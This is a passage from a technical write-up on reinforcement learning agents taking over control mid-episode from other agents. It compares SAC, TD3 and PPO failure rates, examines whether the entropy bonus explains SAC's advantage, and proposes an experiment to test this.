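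Return is a poor guide to relay performance. The SA-PPO humanoids had the highest return but failed in 63 to 68 per cent of takeovers from SAC, TD3 and PPO agents, compared with 34 to 49 per cent for SAC. On Ant, PPO had a lower return than TD3 but failed less than half as often. Self-Trajectory Augmentation, which restarts SAC from states it has already visited, cut SAC's failure rate on Humanoid by 70 to 89 per cent, depending on which agents it took over from, but raised its return by only 4 per cent.

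A few badly trained agents can't account for the gap between SAC and TD3 on Humanoid. TD3's returns there had a standard deviation of 1,516, which suggests that at least one agent was much weaker than the rest. But even if one of the ten had failed in every takeover from other TD3 agents, excluding it would lower TD3's average failure rate only from 60.5 to 56.1 per cent, still far above SAC's 33.6 per cent when taking over from the same TD3 agents.

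The entropy bonus is the best supported of the three explanations, mostly by experiments with obstacles, disturbances and displaced objects. Nobody has shown that it causes SAC's advantage in the relay test.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

The cleanest way to test the entropy bonus is to vary it within a single algorithm. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this by training ten PPO agents without noise at each of five entropy settings, then testing them with noisy observations. It uses one algorithm because comparisons between algorithms are uncertain. The same design would work with relay states instead of noise.

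A researcher could train SAC agents with every combination of several fixed entropy weights, including zero, and several replay buffer sizes. At a weight of zero, the policy would become nearly deterministic, so the agent would need added noise like TD3's to keep exploring. All agents should have the same network, action limits and number of training steps. In testing, they should take over from the same stranger agents, with action sampling switched off. The researcher would also save copies of each agent throughout training.

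If entropy itself reduces failures, failure rates should fall as the entropy weight rises, even among copies of an agent with equal return and equal buffers. If the replay data matter, failure rates should fall as the buffer grows at a fixed entropy weight. If skill alone explains the failures, copies with the same return should fail equally often whatever their settings. Measuring the spread of states each agent visits would then show whether entropy works by widening the training data or by teaching the agent to keep a safer margin.

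Part of this could be done with existing methods. Lan and colleagues trained 40 SAC humanoids with random settings, including the entropy weight, but used the best ten only as strangers, the agents that others take over from. Having all 40 take over from other agents would give a first estimate of how failure depends on the entropy weight, although learning rates, batch sizes and networks also varied. A full experiment would need more agents than the relay study had. Reliably detecting a difference of 15 percentage points in failure rate would take about 63 agents per setting if the standard deviation across agents is 30 points, and about nine if it is 11 points.
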